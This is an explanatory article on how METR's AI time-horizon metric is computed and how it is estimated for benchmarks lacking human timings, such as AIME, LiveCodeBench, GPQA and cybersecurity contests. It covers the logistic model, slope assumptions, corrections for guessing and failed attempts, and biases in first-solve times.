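# Estimating AI time horizons from benchmarks that never timed humans

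## What a time horizon measures and why it needs human times

An AI model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model with a one-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a professional an hour, more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones.

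A time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of human work, which in principle gives different benchmarks a common unit. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, normally yields a percentage. Sixty percent on one benchmark is hard to compare with sixty percent on another, and a single benchmark can rarely compare a very weak model with a very strong one, because the first scores near zero and the second near a hundred. But calculating a time horizon requires knowing how long the tasks take people, and for most benchmarks nobody has measured this. Researchers then have to infer the human times from other evidence.

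### One task and one success curve

One of METR's tasks is to write a short Python program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. METR lists the task at 56 minutes of human work. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a later revision of the measurements, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, also had a time horizon of 56 minutes on the original set of tasks. The model's predicted chance of success on a task of this length is therefore 50%.

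The prediction comes from a logistic model, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success as a function of the logarithm of human task time:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of completing the task, t is the human time for the task, and h is the model's time horizon. The slope, β, sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), into the probability p. Each AI model gets its own h and β. The human times are fixed in advance, and the fitting procedure looks for the h and β that make the model's actual successes and failures most likely.

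When t equals h, the difference of the logarithms is zero and σ(0) is one half. That is why h is the 50% time horizon. For an 80% horizon the odds of success must be four to one, so β(log h − log t) has to equal log 4, which gives

t = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

For any other success rate p, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon as h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β). The steeper the slope, the closer the 80% horizon is to the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 1.0 and 0.77 per natural-log unit of task length.

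At a slope of 0.86, the gap is fivefold, and each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.60, which cuts the odds by a little under half. With h at 56 minutes, the 80% horizon is about 11 minutes, and the curve gives these chances of success for five of METR's example tasks. They are the formula's predictions at a typical slope, not Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recorded results.

| Task | Human time | Predicted chance of success |
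|---|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds | above 99% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 97% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 83% |
| Convert data by inferring the rules from examples | 56 minutes | 50% |
| Speed up a trading program with custom graphics-chip code | 8 hours | 14% |

A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average over tasks that differ a good deal. METR's running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon therefore describes a population of tasks more than it predicts the result on any one of them.

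A time horizon also doesn't measure how long an AI system can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and the equation doesn't include their running time. A task's length also has to come from a single connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. This matters for any benchmark whose items are long only because they contain a lot of material.

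### Where the equation comes from

Psychologists and educational testers have used curves of this kind for decades in item response theory, which places the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. In a simple version, the log-odds of a right answer depend on ability minus difficulty, and the statistician estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers alone. The scale has no natural unit, because one can shift or stretch all the numbers and adjust the slope to match without changing any prediction.

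The time horizon replaces that abstract difficulty with the logarithm of human time, so ability becomes log h, which can be converted back into minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this anchoring to an outside scale the key idea of METR's work and cite the Lexile framework for reading as a similar, older approach. They also describe the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory too but has no such anchor. Because it needs no human times, it can combine many benchmarks, but its scores can't be read as hours. Anchoring to human time assumes that difficulty for an AI model rises in step with the logarithm of human time, which is only roughly true.

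### METR's original measurement

For their March 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three main sources. HCAST, a collection of software tasks, contributed 97 that take between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, contributed seven, each with a nominal length of eight hours. The remaining 66 were new, single steps of a programmer's work that take between one and 30 seconds. The study could hardly have placed the oldest models without these short tasks, because the horizon of GPT-2, from 2019, came out at two seconds.

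METR then timed paid professionals as they did the tasks. They worked in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and had about five years of relevant experience on average. A human baseline is the recorded time of a qualified person under such conditions. The study used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. When several people succeeded at a task, METR defined the task's length as the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For 21 tasks, all from HCAST, the study had no baseline and relied on a researcher's estimate. METR explains that a task lacks a baseline when nobody attempted it or nobody who attempted it succeeded.

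Each AI model ran as an agent, with software that let it use tools and take many steps, and attempted each task about eight times. The researchers scored every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, they set a pass mark at human level; for the RE-Bench problems, this was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Each task in a group of similar tasks counted for less, so that one large group could not dominate the fit.

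The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Across models from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), and the 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same pace. METR has since revised both its tasks and its software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates the time-horizon chart with METR's latest figures. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

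### How firm the human times are

Human times vary even when they are measured directly. METR estimates that 80% of individual baseline attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's "true" length. Who does the task can make a bigger difference. Kwa and colleagues took a handful of real software fixes from METR's own projects and found that outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. METR's horizons therefore refer to the time that a capable newcomer, such as a newly hired engineer, would need. The same model would have a much shorter horizon if it were measured against people who already know the project.

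In the original study, only 286 of the 558 human baseline attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, and the calculation of task length ignored the other 272. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors defends this choice, saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but concedes that counting the failures would increase the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28–47%.

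In the same reanalysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation. This is unsurprising under the logistic model. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every AI model's horizon is too short by that factor too, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's does not change. Errors that grow or shrink with task length, however, stretch or compress the trend. The METR note cites a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who worries that because most of the longer tasks have no baselines, consistently misjudging their length could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

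### Why most benchmarks have no human times

A benchmark can score models without human times. Its makers need only questions, correct answers or a program that checks them, and a rule for adding up the marks. Timing people is an added expense that rises in proportion to the length of the tasks, and the tasks have to get longer as models improve.

The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that collecting two human baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. That is more human time than METR's entire original study used. The estimate also doesn't account for failed attempts. If people failed 32-hour tasks as often as they failed METR's longer ones, getting two successes per task would take roughly twice as many attempts.

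METR set the standard for timing people, but it now depends on duration estimates for the tasks that matter most to its newest results. A duration estimate is a figure for human task time that does not come from a baseline on the task in question. The original study used estimates instead of baselines for 21 tasks, or about one in eight. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and by Nguyen and Fithian's count, the human time for 29% of these is an expert's estimate. Measured times were scarcest for the longest tasks, with only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more having one. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the suite behind the November 2026 figures are estimates.

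Estimating time horizons is usually harder for benchmarks outside software, since there may be no timed human attempts to check an estimate against. A substitute for METR's procedure still has to fill in the same equation, so it needs a human time t for each task, or at least for each group of similar tasks, along with the AI models' scores and a slope β. The slope can be estimated from the scores if they are reported for each task. Otherwise it has to come from another set of tasks.

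## Turning a benchmark score into a time horizon

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng worked out a way to convert published benchmark scores into time horizons, to see whether the trend METR had found in software also appears in other fields, such as contest mathematics, science questions and operating a computer through its screen. They chose nine existing benchmarks for which they could estimate how long the tasks take people and many leading AI models had public scores.

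In converting scores to time horizons, METR takes the human times as given, although they come from sources as different as exam time limits and video lengths. If a benchmark has results for each task, or at least for each difficulty level, METR uses them to estimate both the horizon and the slope. If it has only an overall score, METR assumes a slope of about 0.6, the average for AI models on METR's own software tasks, and estimates only the horizon.

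### What a slope of 0.6 means

The meaning of a slope of 0.6 depends on the base of the logarithm applied to task length. The formulas METR published in 2026 use natural logarithms, so the slope is the drop in the log-odds of success when a task becomes about 2.72 times as long. Nguyen and Fithian write the same model with base-2 logarithms, so their slope is the drop when task length doubles. Multiplying the natural-log slope by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, gives the slope per doubling.

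The cross-domain study measures slopes per doubling. METR explains there that a slope of 0.25 means a 1.28-fold change in the odds of failure each time task length doubles, and e^0.25 is indeed 1.28. With a slope per natural-log unit, the change would be 2^0.25, or 1.19. The value of 0.6 also makes sense only in this unit. The four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found between 50% and 80% horizons takes a slope between 0.54 and 0.69 per doubling. A slope of 0.6 per natural-log unit would make the gap tenfold. The equation is therefore

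p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

with β per doubling.

The figure of 0.6 may be slightly too low, because until March 2026 METR's fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. The error was probably small. After removing the penalty, METR tried fitting one slope to all AI models together. Adjusted for noise in the human times, this version gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 30 minutes, which imply a slope of 0.58 per doubling.

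The slope is also an average over a wide range of task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian found that on METR's tasks, difficulty for AI models barely rises as human completion time goes from 2 to 30 minutes. A benchmark whose tasks all fall in that range may therefore have a quite different slope.

### Fitting the horizon and the slope together

LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive-programming problems, has separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems. METR assigned these levels typical human times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes. Suppose an AI model solves 80% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones, and every problem takes exactly its level's typical time. The log-odds of success then fall from 1.39 to −1.39 while task length rises fivefold, which is 2.32 doublings. Dividing the drop of 2.77 by 2.32 gives a slope of 1.19 per doubling. The 50% point lies halfway between the two levels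 on a logarithmic scale, at √(8 × 40), or about 18 minutes.

Two levels fix two unknowns exactly, but a third level usually doesn't fit. The curve in this example predicts 45% on the medium problems. If the model actually solves 60% of them, no logistic curve passes through all three scores, and the fit has to be a compromise. METR finds it by maximum likelihood, the same criterion as in its original measurement. For a level with n problems, of which the model solved k, the logarithm of the probability of that result is, apart from a constant,

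k · log p + (n − k) · log(1 − p)

where p is the success rate that the curve predicts for the level. A computer adds up these terms and adjusts h and β until the sum is as large as possible. Levels with more problems count for more. When a benchmark has results for each task, every task is in effect its own level.

Problems within a level take different amounts of time. For LiveCodeBench, METR assumes the human times in each level are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between half and twice the typical time. The predicted score for the level is the curve's average over that range.

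The likelihood formula treats every attempt as independent, which is wrong when a model attempts the same task several times. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the runs in METR's own data were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. Eight runs on one task therefore provide much less information than one run on each of eight tasks. The fitted curve can still be right, as Nguyen and Fithian note, but error bars that assume independent runs would be too narrow.

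Mistakes in the human times can distort the slope. If some tasks labelled as 40 minutes really take 10, and some labelled as 10 minutes really take 40, the difference in success between short and long tasks shrinks, and the fitted curve becomes shallower than the true one. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of AI performance on labor-market tasks by Mertens and colleagues, simulates this effect by starting from a slope taken from earlier work and adding more and more random error to the task durations behind 60,845 evaluations of AI models. For any benchmark whose durations are estimates, poor estimates will tend to make the fitted slope too low.

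### Finding the horizon from one overall score

Many combinations of horizon and slope fit a single percentage score equally well. A model that scores 90% on ten-minute tasks may have a long horizon and a shallow slope, or a shorter horizon and a steep one. METR fixes the slope at 0.6 and searches for the horizon that reproduces the score.

Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take 5 minutes, the other half take 20, and an AI model scores 70% overall. A trial horizon of 10 minutes predicts 65% on the short tasks and 35% on the long ones, an average of 50%, which is too low. A horizon of 40 minutes predicts an average of 75%, which is too high, so the answer lies between the two. Twenty minutes gives 63%, 28 minutes gives just under 70%, and a few more steps lead to 29 minutes. This is a binary search, in which each trial halves the remaining range. It works because a longer horizon always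 raises the predicted score, so only one horizon can match.

If all tasks take the same time t, no search is necessary, because the equation can be solved directly:

h = t · 2^(logit(s)/β)

Here s is the score as a fraction, and logit(s) is its log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)). For a benchmark of ten-minute tasks, the horizon depends on the slope as follows.

| Overall score | β = 0.3 per doubling | β = 0.6 | β = 1.2 |
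|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 seconds | 2 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 50% | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 60% | 26 minutes | 16 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 90% | 27 hours | 127 minutes | 36 minutes |

At a score of 50%, the slope has no effect on the horizon. At 60%, a fourfold difference in slope changes the horizon by a factor of two, which is modest for this field. At 90%, the same difference changes the horizon from about half an hour to more than three working days, and the published score can't be used to tell which is right. Very low scores are similarly unreliable, but there a shallow slope makes the horizon shorter rather than longer. METR warns that the method can produce large errors when the horizon is far from a benchmark's median task length, and recommends it only when the scores are not detailed enough for maximum likelihood.

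Such extrapolation drew criticism before the full study came out. *Cross-domain time horizon*, a short post with preliminary results, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a horizon of about 5,000 minutes on Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos up to an hour long. A commenter guessed that the figure had been extrapolated from the model's score of about 85% and called this dubious. Most of the excess came from a unit error, and the corrected figure was 80 minutes, but the post's author accepted the commenter's other objections, including that AI models' scores on this benchmark hardly depend on video length.

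### Allowing for lucky guesses

An AI model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. Kwa and colleagues ignored guessing in their original measurement, since only some of their shortest tasks were multiple-choice and the correction would have affected only GPT-2 and GPT-3. The cross-domain study includes benchmarks made up entirely of such questions, among them GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. METR therefore adds a chance parameter, c, for the probability of guessing correctly. In the standard form from item response theory, the equation becomes

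p = c + (1 − c) · σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

METR sets c to 1/n for a multiple-choice question with n options and to zero for free-response questions. For the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), it uses 1/1000, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

When all tasks take equally long, the correction replaces the score s with (s − c)/(1 − c). With four options, a score of 60% becomes 47%. On ten-minute questions with a slope of 0.6, this lowers the horizon from 16 minutes to just under 9. A score of 90% gives 87 minutes instead of 127. The correction matters most for weak models. A score of 30% gives 28 seconds instead of nearly 4 minutes, and a model at or below 25% has no horizon. For AIME, the correction is too small to matter unless a model gets almost everything wrong.

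Correcting for guessing also slightly changes what the horizon means, because the 50% success rate at t = h excludes correct guesses. On four-option questions, a model at that point gets 62.5% right, since it solves half of them and guesses a quarter of the rest correctly. The correction assumes blind guessing, so a model that can rule out two wrong options before guessing will look more capable than it is.

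### When task length says too little about difficulty

The fitting procedure will usually return a horizon even if how long a task takes humans has little to do with how hard it is for AI models. METR therefore leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the AI models have a fitted slope below 0.25 per doubling of task length. At a slope of 0.25, tasks have to become more than 400 times as long before a model's success rate falls from 90% to 50%. METR also omits a few individual models whose slopes are below this limit on the benchmarks it keeps.

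Video-MME shows why such a limit is useful. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the typical lengths are one minute and 45 minutes, the slope is about 0.15 per doubling of length. By METR's extrapolation, the model would drop below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Nobody has tested it on videos close to that length, and such a figure mostly reflects how flat the curve is.

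However, a low slope could mean either that longer tasks are no harder for AI models or that the human times are too inaccurate to show a real relationship. The rule excludes the benchmark in both cases. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes exclusion weak evidence about the field itself.

The rule also can't exclude a benchmark that has only overall scores, because the assumed slope of 0.6 passes the test automatically. METR's list of possible future experiments begins with collecting task-level results for four benchmarks to test how strongly task length and difficulty are related on them. The four are OSWorld and WebArena, which test computer and web use; MATH, a collection of contest problems; and RLBench, a set of simulated robot tasks. For fields with two or more benchmarks, METR mentions the possible stopgap of estimating a rough slope by comparing scores across them. But benchmarks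 differ in more than task length, and METR considers this a significant problem.

### How a wrong slope distorts the trend

To estimate a trend, METR keeps only the AI models whose horizon exceeded that of every earlier model, and fits connected straight line segments to their horizons by release date. It calculates the doubling time from the period when the fitted line is within the benchmark's range of task lengths, from the 2nd to the 98th percentile, or a narrower range if there is less data. This keeps the most extreme extrapolations out of the doubling time but doesn't remove the effect of a wrong slope.

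Suppose again that all tasks take the same time t, and that every AI model has the same true slope. A model's log-odds of success are then β_true · (log₂ h_true − log₂ t). The overall-score method divides these log-odds by the assumed slope instead of the true one, which gives

log₂ h_est − log₂ t = (β_true/β_assumed) · (log₂ h_true − log₂ t)

The method thus multiplies every model's distance from the benchmark's task length, measured in doublings, by the same ratio. If the true slope is twice the assumed one, a model whose real horizon is one doubling above t appears to be two doublings above it. Progress over time stretches in the same way, so

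estimated doubling time = true doubling time × β_assumed/β_true

If the true doubling time is six months and the assumed slope is 0.6, a benchmark with a true slope of 1.2 would appear to have a doubling time of three months, and one with a true slope of 0.3 would appear to have a doubling time of twelve months. Two fields advancing at the same rate could therefore seem to differ fourfold. A wrong slope is more serious for trends than a constant error in the human times, which does not change the doubling time.

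### METR's checks of the method

METR tested the overall-score method on its own software tasks, where it already knew the horizons from the original procedure. It ignored the task-level results, kept each AI model's overall success rate, and assumed a slope of 0.6. The new horizons were always within a factor of two of the original ones and usually within 25%. METR attributes most of the remaining difference to the original procedure's weighting of similar tasks, which the overall success rate doesn't include.

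This is a good result, but METR's tasks are about the easiest test of the method. The assumed slope is right on average because it comes from the same tasks. The tasks also range from one second to 16 hours, so the slope matters less than it would on a benchmark of ten-minute tasks. A shallower curve predicts more failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and more successes on longer ones. If there are plenty of tasks on both sides, the two effects nearly cancel, and the overall score depends mainly on where in the range the horizon falls.

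For tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between one second and 16 hours, an overall score of 60% gives a horizon of about 12 minutes at a slope of either 0.6 or 1.2 per doubling, and 15 minutes at 0.3. The slope's effects no longer cancel near the top of the range, where few longer tasks remain. A score of 90% gives about 6 hours at a slope of 1.2, 9 hours at 0.6 and 49 hours at 0.3. This eightfold spread is still far smaller than the 45-fold spread for ten-minute tasks. The same reasoning helps explain why, as *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay from December 2025, observes, accuracy on the HCAST tasks alone predicts the steady exponential trend in METR's horizons.

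LiveCodeBench is a harder test for the overall-score method because its typical times run only from 8 to 40 minutes. METR found that the method gave a faster trend there than maximum likelihood did. It also gave OpenAI's o4-mini, which had high scores, a much longer horizon when the real one was only somewhat longer. METR's explanation, which is consistent with the algebra, is that the true slope on LiveCodeBench is far above 0.6.

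METR doesn't state the slope in its text, but a footnote allows a rough estimate. According to the footnote, LiveCodeBench would have the same slope as METR's own tasks only if hard problems took about 40 times as long as easy ones, instead of the five times METR assumed. This implies a slope for LiveCodeBench of about 1.4 per doubling. The overall-score method should then give a doubling time a little under half the one from maximum likelihood. These estimates depend on the assumed times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes, in which METR has limited confidence. If hard problems take ten or fifteen times as long as easy ones, the true slope is lower and the maximum-likelihood trend is also too slow. METR regards a 40-fold difference as unlikely, but smaller errors in the same direction are plausible.

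For AIME, METR compared overall scores collected from the web with Epoch AI's results for each question. The overall scores again gave a faster trend, but METR thinks this is probably because data for models from early 2024 are missing, so this comparison is weak evidence about the slope. *Cross-domain time horizon* gave a preliminary estimate that contest mathematics had improved about 50-fold in a year, doubling roughly every two months, whereas the full study found a doubling time of about three months. The full study had switched to Epoch's results for each question and had begun adjusting the human times for people who fail, and either change could explain the difference.

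GPQA Diamond raises a further problem because its slope seems to fall as AI models improve. The time humans need for a question appeared to be strongly related to the results of the older GPT-4 Turbo but only weakly to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If so, a fixed slope of 0.6 should understate progress. If a strong model with a true slope of 0.3 scores 90% on ten-minute tasks, its horizon is 27 hours, but the overall-score method gives about two. METR instead describes the overall-score trend on GPQA as the steeper one and attributes this to the low slopes of the strongest models. It then introduces LiveCodeBench as the opposite case, although the overall-score trend is steeper there too. Low slopes should make the overall-score trend shallower, so METR's wording is probably a slip, and the GPQA comparison is poor evidence in either direction until someone checks it against the data.

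The long horizons that come with low slopes may not be real either. METR lists OpenAI's o3-mini as having both on GPQA Diamond, and suggests checking whether errors in the answer key are the cause. Even a few such errors would matter, because they make a strong model fail questions it should find easy, and maximum likelihood is very sensitive to those failures. METR's 2026 note explains that when a model scores 90% on tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%, the fitted slope becomes shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

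## Human times inferred from contest limits and first solves

Researchers can estimate human times from exam time limits and from online competitions, many of which record when somebody first solved each problem. Neither figure is the time a skilled person needs for a particular task, because an exam limit covers a whole set of questions and a first-solve time belongs to the fastest entrant. Anyone using these figures has to choose a reference contestant and decide how to count the people who fail.

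### Dividing three hours among 15 questions

The AIME gives contestants 180 minutes for 15 questions, which get harder from first to last. METR did not time anyone on Mock AIME, a benchmark in the same format. Kwa, who had taken the real exam four times in high school, estimated how long contestants should allow for each question. He assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest and that the times are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale.

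Each question then takes a fixed multiple, r, of the time for the one before it. Fifteen questions have 14 steps between them, so r is 5^(1/14), or about 1.12. If the first question takes a minutes, the whole exam takes

a(1 + r + r² + … + r¹⁴) ≈ 37.8a

Setting the total to 180 minutes gives 4.8 minutes for the first question, 10.6 for the eighth and 23.8 for the last. The time limit fixes only the total, so assuming a tenfold range instead of a fivefold one would give times from 3 to 30 minutes.

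The limit is also the time allowed, not the time taken, so it is the same for someone who finishes in two hours and someone who runs out of time. A contestant who scores 10 has probably spent part of the three hours on questions they never solved, and the limit doesn't show how much. Still, an error in the total does limited harm, because it changes every question's time by the same factor and so doesn't change the doubling time.

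### Counting the people who fail

Twenty-four minutes is a poor measure of the last question's difficulty if most people who spend 24 minutes on it get nowhere. METR therefore raises the human time to allow for failure. The result is a success-adjusted duration, the total human time one should expect to spend before somebody succeeds. Suppose each attempt takes t minutes and succeeds with probability p. One success then takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected time is

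D = t/p

For OSWorld, for instance, METR multiplies every human time by 1/0.7236, because people succeeded on 72.36% of the tasks.

The reference person for Mock AIME would score about 10 out of 15, which METR equates with roughly the top 250 contestants in the United States. METR estimated this person's chance of solving each question from assumptions about question difficulty, and the chances fall from 0.98 on the first question to 0.10 on the last. Dividing each question's time by that chance barely changes the estimate for the first question, from 4.8 to 4.9 minutes, but raises the estimate for the last from 24 minutes to about 240, which is longer than the whole exam. The hardest question is then estimated to take about 50 times as long as the easiest, instead of five times.

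The adjustment affects both the horizons and the trend. METR puts contest mathematics in a group of fields with horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more. No Mock AIME question takes longer than 24 minutes on the unadjusted times, so any such horizon would be an extrapolation. The adjustment also widens the range of question times from fivefold (2.3 doublings) to 50-fold (5.6 doublings). AI horizons that move from the easiest question to the hardest gain more than three extra doublings in the same calendar time. Without the adjustment, METR's doubling time for Mock AIME would be roughly seven months instead of about three.

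METR acknowledges that the questions would take top scorers less time, and says it chose this ability level to roughly match the people behind its other human times. The choice makes a very large difference. If the log-odds of success fall in equal steps from the first question to the last, METR's reference person scores 9.3 on average, close to the intended 10. The other two rows of this table are for a person who is better or worse by the equivalent of five questions.

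| Average score | Chance of solving the last question | First question, adjusted | Last question, adjusted | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.1 | 49% | 4.8 minutes | 48 minutes | 10-fold |
| 9.3 (METR's reference) | 10% | 4.9 minutes | 4 hours | 49-fold |
| 4.7 | 1.2% | 5.6 minutes | 32 hours | 340-fold |

All three contestants have the same time limit and spend the same 24 minutes on the last question, but the question's length varies from under an hour to four working days, depending only on how good the contestant is. Any plausible error in the 180 minutes is small compared with that range.

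The formula also assumes that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one. If one contestant in ten solves the last question, and does so in 24 minutes, the formula gives 240 minutes per success. The total would be only 69 minutes (24 + 45) if the other nine each gave up after five minutes. This is quite likely in an exam, since it makes sense to leave a hopeless question and go back to check the others.

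Success-adjusted durations also fit poorly with METR's rule that work many people could do at the same time doesn't make a task longer. If ten contestants attempted the last AIME question at once, there is a 65% chance that at least one would solve it within 24 minutes. A success-adjusted duration is closer to the total time people would spend to get a task done than to the length of the task, and it doesn't imply that one person with four hours would solve the question.

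METR does not adjust the human times for its own software tasks to account for failure. By ErnestScribbler's figures, doing so would raise horizons by less than 50%, whereas the same adjustment makes the hardest AIME question ten times as long. "Human time" is therefore defined differently for software and mathematics, and the difference is largest for the hardest mathematics.

### First solves in security contests

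Security contests come closer to measuring how long tasks take people. In a capture-the-flag contest, each task hides a piece of text, called the flag, which a team can find only by solving the task. The team submits the flag to prove it succeeded, and the contest software usually logs the time. The first-solve time, which contestants call "first blood", runs from the start of the contest until the first team submits the correct flag.

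Cybench, a benchmark of 40 such tasks, includes these times. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* describes the tasks as coming from four professional-level contests and covering a wide range of difficulty. Other research also relies on the benchmark, including *BRIDGE* (2026), which uses it to test a method of inferring human times from AI models' results.

In July 2025 Sean Peters, a software engineer, applied METR's method to offensive security, the practice of breaking into systems. He combined Cybench with four other task sets for a total of 552 tasks, ranging from terminal commands that take a second to a contest problem with a first-solve time of 25 hours. Only the 40 Cybench tasks (7%) had human times based on contest records. Peters did some of the shortest tasks himself to get reference times and estimated the rest of them. Another 150 tasks came from student contests, and he estimated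 their times with a language model's help, using Cybench tasks as reference points. The first-solve times therefore influenced the human time assigned to every task over about four minutes.

He originally planned to collect submission logs from old contests, which would have shown every team's solve time for each task, not just the first. But most of the contest websites had disappeared or were inaccessible, and the benchmarks' makers didn't reply to him.

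Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of about six minutes, and that the horizon had doubled roughly every five months since GPT-2. Each model attempted each task only once, and few tasks were longer than ten minutes. The estimates for individual models are therefore noisy, and Peters thought chance was the most likely reason that OpenAI's small o4-mini had a slightly longer horizon than its larger o3.

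Six minutes is a tenth of the roughly 60-minute horizon that Peters took from METR's software study. The gap is wider when both figures are for the same model, since Kwa and colleagues estimated o3's horizon at about 110 minutes. Peters suggested that security work may really be harder for AI models, because it involves long exploration with little feedback and one wrong step can ruin an attempt. But he also thought that much of the gap could come from the human times, because elite contest teams are probably much faster than the professionals METR hired. A commenter on *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, the forum version of the study, objected that a first solve is the fastest time in a group, not a typical expert's time. Peters agreed that this could be a significant part of the explanation.

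### How far a first solve is from a typical time

For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose that contest entrants' times vary as much as METR's human baselines, with 80% within a factor of three of the typical time. Suppose also that the times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that all entrants start at once. The fastest of ten will then typically need about a quarter of the usual time, the fastest of 100 about a ninth, and the fastest of 1,000 about a sixteenth. Picking the fastest of 100 ordinary professionals would almost produce a tenfold gap, even if none were unusually skilled.

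Contest winners tend to be unusually skilled. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports how long people of different skill levels took on the same contest tasks. On one task, beginners averaged three hours, intermediates about 1 hour 40 minutes and experts 37 minutes. On another, a single expert took six minutes and intermediates averaged almost an hour. The samples are small and times vary widely within each level, but five- or tenfold differences between levels are as large as the gap Peters was trying to explain.

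First-solve times also usually come from teams. If a team of five submits a flag after two hours, the solve may have taken anywhere from two to ten person-hours, depending on how many members worked on that task. A first-solve time can therefore understate the person-hours by a factor of up to the team's size.

By contrast, the unknown starting time can make a task seem to take longer than it did. Teams have many tasks to choose from and may work on several in parallel or one after another. If a team starts a task six hours into the contest and solves it in 30 minutes, its first-solve time is six and a half hours. A first-solve time of 25 hours could mean a day of continuous work, or a few hours of work after a night's sleep.

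These errors probably vary from task to task, which distorts the trend more than a constant error would. Hundreds of teams may solve an easy task, and the fastest will be far ahead of the typical one. If only a few teams solve the hardest task, the first of them is closer to a typical solver, and its time is more likely to include hours spent on something else. Suppose 1,000 entrants solve a task that typically takes an hour, and ten solve one that typically takes ten hours. By the same calculation as before, the first-solve times would be about 4 minutes and 2 hours 40 minutes, so a tenfold difference in typical times becomes a 43-fold difference in first-solve times. As with the adjustment for Mock AIME, stretching the range of human times makes AI progress look faster.

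First-solve times alone can't be corrected for failure, because the correction also requires knowing how many teams tried each task and gave up. AI 2027 avoids part of this problem by measuring task length as the time a top professional team of five would take. Its "hacking horizon" is the length of task that an AI model can solve half the time. This definition suits contest data better, but the resulting hours aren't comparable with METR's, which are for one capable newcomer working alone.

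### Asking professionals instead

Peters later founded Lyptus Research, a small non-profit in Sydney, and extended the study with Jack Payne. In a note on their plans, Peters acknowledged that the first study's human times had relied heavily on AI assistance and that all its longer tasks came from contests. He and Payne planned to add tasks based on real vulnerabilities and to pay a security expert to estimate times, which they would reconcile with first-solve times where these existed. The project later grew to ten professionals. In its recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, Lyptus Research offered paid work on tasks matched to each person's skills and asked for "real-world time data".

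Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, describes results that appeared in spring 2026. They draw on a dataset of 291 tasks with records of completed attempts and time estimates "calibrated by 10 offensive cybersecurity professionals". The horizon was 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024.

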